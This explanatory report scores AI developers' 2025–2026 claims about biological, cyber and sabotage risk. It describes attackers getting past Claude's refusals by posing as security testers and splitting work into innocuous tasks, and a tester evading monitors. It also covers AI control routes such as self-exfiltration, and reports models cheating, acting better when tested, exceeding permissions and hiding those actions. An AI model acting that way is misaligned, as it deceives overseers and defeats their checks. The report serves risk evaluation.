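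The result is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Anthropic, quoted by KEYT, describes its newer models as "approaching or exceeding expert performance at challenging scientific tasks", and beginners in 2026 are likely to be better at getting useful answers from them. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not test experts, who are the main concern for novel weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. No comparable public trial of 2026 models is known.

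### A score for Amodei's forecast

The trial took place in the summer of 2025, just as the two years in Amodei's forecast ended. Of the 77 people who used AI without classifiers, 73 failed to complete a simplified version of the work. A lack of manual skill could explain these failures, and Amodei had written about missing knowledge. But the models also got important facts wrong, so AI was not filling in all the missing pieces.

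The evidence for July 2026 is weaker and points the other way. Anthropic thinks its models have likely crossed the threshold for known weapons and may significantly help people who want to make new ones. But this is Amodei's company assessing its own products, and "significantly help" falls well short of "all the missing pieces". The forecast seems to have been partly right. Amodei was right about the direction, but his timing was probably too early if he meant two years and is impossible to judge if he meant three.

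### GPT-5's answers about weapons

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, its case for releasing the model depends mostly on safeguards. When OpenAI releases a "High" model, it implies that it thinks the safeguards its framework requires are good enough.

In July 2026, Business Today reported, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, that a group of ChatGPT users had asked about biological weapons and how to make poisons. OpenAI had labelled GPT-5 potentially high-risk. The company's systems blocked most of these requests, but some users received step-by-step answers that someone with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It had reportedly avoided stricter filters because they might also block scientists and health researchers.

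The account is second-hand and leaves out how many answers got through, how accurate they were and whether a search engine would have found the same material. The laboratory trial shows that an answer a teenager can follow does not necessarily work. Still, the safeguards were supposed to stop users like these, and they stopped only some. OpenAI appears to have accepted that weakness in exchange for a more useful product. That trade-off can be reasonable only if the company has a good idea of how many dangerous answers it is letting through.

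### Anthropic's eleven months without filters

A more basic failure occurred at Anthropic. The company introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, as part of its precautions for Opus 4. In August 2026 it disclosed that until April 2026 these classifiers had not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

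A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic could have noticed a dangerous conversation at the time. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often without screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers covered by the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic conceded that such an attacker could probably have been hired.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately tested the model with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a peaceful or a harmful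 use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is a serious search and its result is reassuring, but staff only sampled the group of people whose job is to ask dangerous questions, and an attacker hoping to go unnoticed would do well to hide among them. Thirty clean transcripts are compatible with problems in up to about one in ten of the rest. The search also depended on Claude to recognise harmful requests in the first place.

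Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from its models' help with such weapons as "very low", but in light of the disclosure the company now says the risk at that time was "low". By its own account, the first rating was too optimistic, though nobody is known to have come to harm. Anthropic had assumed a protection that was missing, and it had not considered the contractor platforms, although the gap was already open.

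Developers usually defend their filters by showing how well they resist jailbreaks, but the gap shows that it also matters whether requests reach the filter at all. If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it screens, but one in ten dangerous requests never reaches it, about 11% will get through, and improving the filter further would hardly help. In a second incident, in April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the exposure from an outside tip and ended it within hours. From the longer gap, the company concluded that other failures of this kind had become more likely to exist without its knowledge.

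### Why the absence of an attack settles little

No biological attack is publicly known to have been carried out with the help of these models. This is about equally consistent with developers' safeguards working and with the sceptics' view that the danger was never real.

Suppose that one capable group attempts an attack each year, and that without AI it would have a 1% chance of success. Consider three possibilities:

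| Possibility | Chance that the attack succeeds | Chance of a year without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives no useful help | 1% | 99% |
| AI could raise the chance to 5%, but safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the increase | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| AI raises the chance to 5% and the safeguards fail | 5% | 95% |

Someone who initially thought the three possibilities equally likely would put them at 34%, 34% and 32% after a year without an attack. They would have learned almost nothing, even about whether the safeguards had failed completely. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever attempts are rare and usually fail.

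A gap in Anthropic's filters gave tens of thousands of people unfiltered access for eleven months, apparently without serious harm. They were contractors doing paid work, and their behaviour is mostly evidence that few people want to make a biological weapon. It provides little evidence of how well the filters work against the rare person who does.

Some users with relevant skills appear to be at least testing developers' safeguards. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One of them asked Claude for help with a grant application to experiment on a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic banned the accounts but was unsure what the scientists intended. The public record doesn't show whether these cases were false alarms about legitimate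 research or whether the company stopped something important.

### Verdicts on the biological claims

| Claim | Precautionary? | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may fill in "all the missing pieces" in two to three years (Amodei, July 2023) | No, a forecast | Partly borne out: false of novices in mid-2025, unclear for 2026 | Pessimistic at two years |
| GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" (OpenAI, January 2024) | No | Borne out, so far as anyone knows | None |
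| Models are close to helping novices (OpenAI, February 2025) | No | Cannot be resolved: OpenAI did not define "meaningful" help | None |
| Claude Opus 4 needs stricter protections (Anthropic, May 2025) | Yes | Cannot be resolved: the later trial found little uplift but could not exclude it | None |
| ChatGPT agent should count as "High" (OpenAI, July 2025) | Yes | Cannot be resolved, for the same reason | None |
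| GPT-5's safeguards are adequate (implied by OpenAI's release, August 2025) | No | Partly borne out: they blocked most of the reported requests | Optimistic |
| Mythos Preview has "likely crossed" the threshold for known weapons (Anthropic, 2026) | No | Cannot be resolved without a new laboratory trial | None |
| The risk from these weapons is "very low" (Anthropic, February 2026) | No | Not borne out: Anthropic raised it to "low" in retrospect | Optimistic |
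| No model has reached the threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, August 2026) | No | Cannot be resolved: Anthropic had narrowed the definition | None |

Developers were too optimistic twice, both times about safeguards, and too pessimistic once, about what a model could do. They put much more effort into testing their models' knowledge of biology than into checking that their filters were switched on.

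## Cyberattack warnings and restricted releases, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can check claims about hacking more easily than claims about biological weapons. A trial of biological skills takes weeks in a laboratory, whereas a tester can see whether a model takes control of a simulated computer network. The claims about hacking also changed quickly. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o below "medium" for help with cyberattacks, and about two years later it placed another model in its highest category of cyber danger.

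The 2024 rating fits the results of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could do the work of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025, models first completed expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. OpenAI's reassurance was therefore reasonable at the time, but it would have been a poor guide to models a year later.

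### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contains the first detailed evidence of an attack run mostly by AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic described the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

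The attackers chose the targets, and a program they had written divided the work into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The attackers approved the most important steps, such as the break-ins and the choice of which data to take.

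Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. Outside security researchers had reason to doubt how much this meant, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other firms could compare with their own records. It also did not explain what the percentage measured. Claude could have done nearly all the work by making thousands of routine requests while a person still controlled the campaign through three decisions.

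Claude's share of the work does not show how much it helped, either. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, and a well-funded state group could probably have broken into some of the targets without AI. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic could benefit from reporting that its model was powerful and that its staff caught the spies. But the report also embarrassed the company by showing that a simple lie had got past Claude's refusals, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented or greatly exaggerated the campaign.

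Anthropic said it had expected AI hacking to improve, partly because its tests showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that attackers had put those capabilities to use at scale sooner than it had expected. Similarly, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

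### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the closest parallel to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, as Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* pointed out soon afterwards. In March, Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A leaked draft blog post called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

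Anthropic's public claims followed on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

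Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release the model to the public, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Such safeguards are hard to build because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave a more specific reason for the restriction in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They were most worried that the model could turn separate flaws into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and combine these into a complete attack.

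Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework. The company's most prominent precaution therefore did not involve a decision about a risk threshold that outsiders could judge right or wrong.

Anthropic may also have given up less by restricting the model than it seemed to. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangers, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). The announcement also brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity, so its motives, like OpenAI's in 2019, may have been mixed.

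Some of the strongest claims about Mythos came from outside Anthropic. Fortune (2026) said Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release, but the announcement does not contain that phrase. In 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a commentator took back his April description of Mythos as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth.

### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

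AISI tested the more modest claim, that the model could carry out a difficult attack by itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's main test, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

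AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, that the earlier version had failed to complete. On shorter tasks, it was so successful that AISI could no longer measure its limits reliably.

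These results confirm a dangerous capability, but only against weak defences. The simulated networks had no security staff responding to the attack, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. Outside testers also found that an early version could not discover a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), according to Anthropic's system card.

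*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compiled the public evidence and separated two skills that the announcement had combined. For one of them, exploiting known flaws, it combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser point the same way, though they left out some of its usual protections, and nearly all the successful attempts used the same two flaws.

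The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's partners had begun to spend far more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools they already used. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, however, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers.

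The evidence for Anthropic's claim about exploits is much stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. Outside research on GPT-2 showed little more than that the feared misuse was feasible, but by May 2026 a government institute had observed Mythos Preview complete the kind of attack that worried Anthropic.

### How soon other developers caught up

In April 2026, Graham forecast that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) forecast that "many other AI companies" would have such models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

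OpenAI was faster than Graham forecast, at least by one measure. By May its GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times, but that doesn't prove it was better than GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by that much about 37% of the time. In Epoch AI's wider comparison, which is better evidence, GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the one that Anthropic's partners received.

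Axios reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, and the Council on Foreign Relations relayed reports in April that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, just under five months after the announcement. If Astra is as capable at hacking as OpenAI claims, Graham was slightly too optimistic, because his earliest date for the danger spreading was about a month too late.

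Models that anyone can download matter more for crime, because no company can monitor their users or cut them off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that only their developers can run. The two downloadable models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The Decoder noted that the downloadable models are also much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

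A simple projection from AISI's figures would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. That may be too early, because Mythos was unusually good for its date. If it was seven months ahead of the trend and downloadable models stay the same distance behind the trend, the equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. A later test supports the later dates. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. It did not refuse to help with the attacks it was capable of.

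This gap is more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that some open-source models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos. If finding bugs is the dangerous skill, Anthropic's head start arguably lasted about two months.

### Two months of restricted access

A group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model despite Anthropic's restriction. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) discussed the incident seventeen days after the announcement. This may be the same episode as the contractors' access described in the previous section. How well such a restriction works depends on the security of every partner and supplier that can reach the model.

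On 2 June Anthropic itself extended access to about 150 more organisations. It wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, alongside Claude Mythos 5. Either the safeguards had improved very quickly or Anthropic had accepted weaker ones than its statement implied. Two days after the release, Epoch AI was still discussing what would happen "if" Mythos's cyber capabilities became widely available, which suggests that ordinary users could not freely use them.

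The US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models, so their public release does not reliably show what happens when everyone has such a model. By 6 October Anthropic was again expanding access, with three tiers for security professionals whose work it had verified.

### OpenAI's path from "High" to "Critical"

Under its safety framework, OpenAI treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, the first time it had given that rating. In a statement quoted by Claw Times, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, and that it was "taking a precautionary approach".

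AISI's tests suggest that this precaution was slightly early. GPT-5.3-Codex was among the models that failed to finish the 32-step attack before Mythos Preview succeeded. GPT-5.5 finished it about three months after OpenAI's decision. OpenAI doesn't define "High" by AISI's simulation, so these results can't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex deserved the rating, but they show that the danger was realistic for OpenAI's models that spring.

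On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level. It began releasing Astra two days later but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

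The August precaution looks well judged in light of the September decision, although OpenAI made both and defined the level in its own framework. The sequence took about seven months, so a developer that waited for definitive evidence of "High" before preparing for "Critical" would have had little time to build its safeguards.

### The missing evidence of large-scale harm

Attackers were already using AI before Mythos. Besides the espionage campaign, criminals had used models to write scripts and automate ransom negotiations. It is harder to tell whether large-scale attacks became "much more likely" in 2026, as Anthropic had reportedly warned.

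This was plausible because an attacker with a model like Mythos could strike before most companies had installed a security update. Most attacks use known flaws that the victims have not yet fixed, because companies need time to test and install updates. Given security updates for Firefox and the core of Windows, Mythos worked out how to exploit some of the flaws those updates fixed, and the longest of its Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours.

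As of early October 2026, no large-scale criminal attack was publicly known to have used Mythos or an equivalent model. *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, an undated assessment by the security company Flare, found no public reports that criminals or hostile states had a model at that level, and rated the immediate risk to organisations as low. In the summer of 2026, developers' own models did break into real systems during tests, but no criminal was directing them.

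As with biological weapons, this record does not refute the warning. Even if the yearly chance of a large-scale attack had tripled from 10% to 30%, a year without one would still be likely. Victims may not discover an attack for months and often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. Anthropic's partners, who had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, had also repaired some that an attacker might have used.

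OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, a model close in capability to the early Mythos Preview, and sceptics could point out in June that no catastrophe had followed. This is some evidence that models at that level do not cause immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners, and criminals had had only a few weeks to change their methods.

### Verdicts on capability, spread and harm

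| Claim | Subject | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was below "medium" for cyberattacks (OpenAI, August 2024) | Capability | Borne out | None |
| AI hacking would keep improving (Anthropic, before November 2025) | Capability | Borne out, but attackers used it at scale sooner than Anthropic expected | Optimistic on timing |
| GPT-5.3-Codex should count as "High" (OpenAI, February 2026, precautionary) | Capability | Cannot be resolved, though a later OpenAI model soon completed AISI's attack | None |
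| Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting flaws (Anthropic, April 2026) | Capability | Borne out for exploiting; cannot be resolved for finding | None |
| Astra might have reached "Critical" (OpenAI, August 2026, precautionary) | Capability | Borne out, by OpenAI's own later decision | None |
| Other companies would release similar models in 6 to 18 months (Graham, April 2026) | Spread | Partly borne out: OpenAI apparently did so in five | Slightly optimistic |
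| Many companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months (Anthropic, June 2026) | Spread | Cannot be resolved before the period ends in June 2027 | None |
| Large-scale attacks were much more likely in 2026 (Anthropic's reported warning, March 2026) | Harm | Cannot be resolved: no such attack is known, but the warning gave no probability | None |
| Mythos Preview should be withheld for now (Anthropic, April 2026, precautionary) | Harm | Cannot be resolved: the delay helped defenders, but nobody knows which attacks it prevented | None |

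## Ratings of "very low" misalignment risk, October 2025 to May 2026

In October 2025 Anthropic began to publish ratings of the risk that a model would do serious harm of its own accord while working for the company that runs it. The first rating, in the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, was a practice run, because Anthropic's policy would require an argument about this risk only for models above a capability threshold. Claude Opus 4, the main model in the pilot, had not reached that threshold.

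### What Anthropic was predicting

Anthropic calls this danger sabotage. In METR's (2025) summary, Anthropic claimed there was no significant risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The rating excludes harm by people who misuse a model, but includes cases where the model only helps make a later catastrophe possible. For instance, a model that writes much of Anthropic's code could leave a hidden weakness in it that a more capable model exploits years later. A model could also falsify safety research, leading Anthropic to trust a safeguard that does not work.

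Later events are therefore a poor test of the rating. The rating has no time limit, and the harm could come long after Anthropic had retired the model. The effect could also be invisible. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the effects that concerned it most. If sabotage raised that likelihood from 2% to 3%, nobody could observe the difference. Any assessment of the rating has to rely more than usual on the argument behind it.

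### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not think this was enough, so they also examined particular routes to harm. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6, based on four claims:

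- *Training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.* Similar models had shown no warning signs in wide use. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 rate its training tasks from 0 to 100 for whether they might encourage a model to seek power, and no task that it managed to rate scored above 18.
- *Tests found no dangerous goals.* Anthropic put the model in simulated situations, studied its internal workings and read records of real use. It did find recklessness, such as sending emails without permission to complete a task.
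- *The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals.* In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model must secretly complete a side task while appearing to do only its assigned work. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning.
- *The model could not carry out complicated plans in secret.* Models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, which people and monitoring programs can read. Without writing anything out, Opus 4.6 could solve only about half of the maths problems that take a person three minutes.

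The claims depend on one another. A clean test result is weak evidence if the model could fool the tests, and monitoring a model's reasoning provides little assurance if the model can plan without it.

Anthropic called its safeguards against sabotage "relatively modest". For over 90% of employees, a monitor built on Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands the model produced. Anthropic had not tested this system end to end, and it did not monitor for sabotage when outside customers used the model.

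Anthropic expected modest safeguards to contain many kinds of sabotage, especially those that required the model to misbehave often or to do something very difficult without an obvious slip. A few clear detections could then lead Anthropic to restrict or withdraw the model. For example, a monitor that checked 10% of actions and recognised 80% of the sabotage it checked would catch a single attempt only 8% of the time, but would catch at least one of 30 independent attempts 92% of the time. Monitoring of this kind helps little against sabotage that needs only a few actions, so there Anthropic relied more on how hard it would be for the model to act without making a visible mistake.

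### Eight routes to harm

Anthropic then graded its protections against eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. The table shows its grades for the two protections it applied most widely.

| Route | Model's lack of inclination | Monitoring and similar checks |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Moderate |
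| Leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to an outside computer | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy of itself inside Anthropic | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at another AI developer | Moderate | Moderate |
| Manipulating decisions in a major government | Strong | Weak |

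Monitoring is not graded "strong" for any route. The case for very low risk therefore depends largely on the belief that Opus 4.6 had no inclination to sabotage anything, and thus on the tests for such an inclination.

### How uncertain claims become one rating

In August 2026 Anthropic expressed this kind of reasoning as the three-term formula described in the first section. The formula multiplies the three terms for each type of misalignment, then adds the products to get the total risk. The February argument fits the same formula, although Anthropic published no numbers for it. The figures below are invented for illustration.

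| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes | Fraction not prevented | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known recklessness | 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Hidden goals that affect most of what the model does | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Dangerous goals that only unusual situations bring out | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Total | | | | 0.08% |

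Hidden goals contribute most of the risk here even though they are very unlikely. The fraction not prevented is high for them because a model that can fool Anthropic's tests can probably fool Anthropic's monitors too.

The 0.5% depends on how often the tests catch dangerous models. Suppose training gives 50 out of 1,000 models hidden dangerous goals. If the tests miss one in ten of those 50 and pass every safe model, 5 dangerous models and 950 safe ones will pass, so a model that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If the tests miss half the dangerous models, that chance rises to 2.6%, and the total risk in the table rises from 0.08% to 0.29%.

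Many people would call both totals "very low". The phrase is vague enough that it could still be accurate despite a serious mistake about the tests, so a reviewer could doubt much of Anthropic's argument and still accept its rating without contradiction.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" after reading an unredacted copy of the report and asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions. But it marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals.

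METR's main worry was that models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better when they do. Anthropic had tried to suppress this awareness inside the model and had also used records of real work, but METR wanted a closer study of how awareness affected the results. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, so the tests might have missed worse misbehaviour too. In METR's measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

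METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk was small for three of the eight routes: deliberately poor research, corrupted training data and manipulated governments. These are the three for which Anthropic had graded the model's lack of inclination "strong". METR thought the tests were not sensitive enough to support so much confidence.

METR also objected to the evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability had become too easy to measure the model's ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured these employees, though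 their first answers may also have been careless. Anthropic apparently did not question the other 11 in the same way, so the follow-up could only make the survey's result more reassuring.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Anthropic had very little of this evidence when it sent METR the report on 11 February. A few weeks without a major incident are good evidence that a model is not openly reckless on a large scale, but weak evidence about hidden sabotage. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle avoid suspicion for many months, though it thought this very unlikely at the current level of ability.

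Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, including a complaint that Anthropic had not made testable claims about the abilities that sabotage would require. But METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review. METR says Anthropic had only one minor point reworded, to protect confidential information. The published criticisms suggest that Anthropic did not use its veto to silence METR, though a reviewer who knows about the veto may still be more cautious.

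### A conclusion without adequate evidence

Also in February 2026, Anthropic published its first company-wide risk report under a rewritten safety policy. One section covered automated research, in which models take over the work of scientists and engineers. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

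METR reviewed this section and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that models could substantially speed up AI research, and so increase the risk, well before they could do all of it.

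METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research required in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

METR was therefore questioning the basis for Anthropic's conclusion, without claiming the conclusion was wrong. A doctor who declares a patient healthy after reading someone else's blood test may well be right, but has no good reason to say so. The danger is that the same method would also have reassured a sick patient.

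A survey can have this problem even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose it would give a reassuring result 90% of the time for a safe model and 60% of the time for a dangerous one. Someone who began with a 10% estimate of danger should lower it only to about 7% after a reassuring result. An unsupported claim that turns out to be true is not an optimistic error, but it is a reason to expect errors later if the developer keeps using the same method on more capable models.

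### Mythos Preview and a higher "very low"

By April 2026 Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's misalignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far and also the one with the greatest misalignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

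Anthropic assessed separately whether the model would attempt sabotage and whether an attempt would succeed. It had "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt sabotage, which was less confidence than it had in earlier models. The model occasionally ignored instructions in order to get around technical obstacles to a task. In fewer than one in 500,000 responses, it was also dishonest about these actions or tried to make them harder to notice. The severe cases all involved early versions, which Anthropic's staff had already used widely. The company admitted that when it decided to start using the model internally, it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed".

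Anthropic also lowered at least one of the grades in the table above for four of the six routes it assessed this time. It left out the routes involving other developers and governments because few outsiders had access to the model. For example, it now graded the model's lack of inclination to run an unmonitored copy of itself as "weak", because the model might do so just to get around a limit on its permissions. Anthropic did give more credit than before to its staff's habit of checking the model's research. Its overall rating for Mythos Preview still began with "very low". Anthropic had never defined an upper limit for that phrase, so outsiders could not tell how close the model was to the next rating. In August it raised the rating to "low" in a report on newer models.

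The two ratings also cover slightly different risks. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes work as a possible source of catastrophe. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" but included any "significantly harmful" outcome, not only "catastrophic" ones.

Monitoring had improved in the meantime. METR had recommended checking close to 100% of the model's coding work instead of about 10%, and by April Anthropic was screening nearly all the reasoning that Mythos Preview produced in its most common internal tools. A METR employee then spent three weeks trying to get past the monitors. The employee's best strategy almost always worked. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find such a strategy by itself, because it could not practise against the monitors and did not name their main weaknesses when asked to guess.

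The April report also revealed a mistake in the February one, which had said that Anthropic did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning "to appear in any particular way". A technical error had let the programs that score a model's work see its reasoning during part of its training. The error affected about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and it had also affected Opus 4.6. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out its real reasons, and Anthropic did not know whether the error had made either model's reasoning less trustworthy. One of the reasons for the February rating was therefore weaker than Anthropic had believed, and neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review had identified the problem.

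### What could have refuted the ratings

The Opus 4.6 report was fairly open to refutation in its details. Anthropic listed findings that would undermine its case unless further investigation resolved them, including:

- a model scoring above 60% on SHADE-Arena
- a model of similar ability managing to smuggle its own weights out of Anthropic
- a model that had passed the tests attempting an unexpected and seriously harmful action
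- Anthropic using a model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing.

Outsiders could check few of these without Anthropic's help. Any of them would have refuted the argument, but Anthropic could still have judged the risk very low on other grounds. Only a catastrophe or near-catastrophe would have clearly contradicted the rating. The Mythos Preview report has no such list. Anthropic wrote only that it would probably repeat the analysis for new training runs that could change its assessment.

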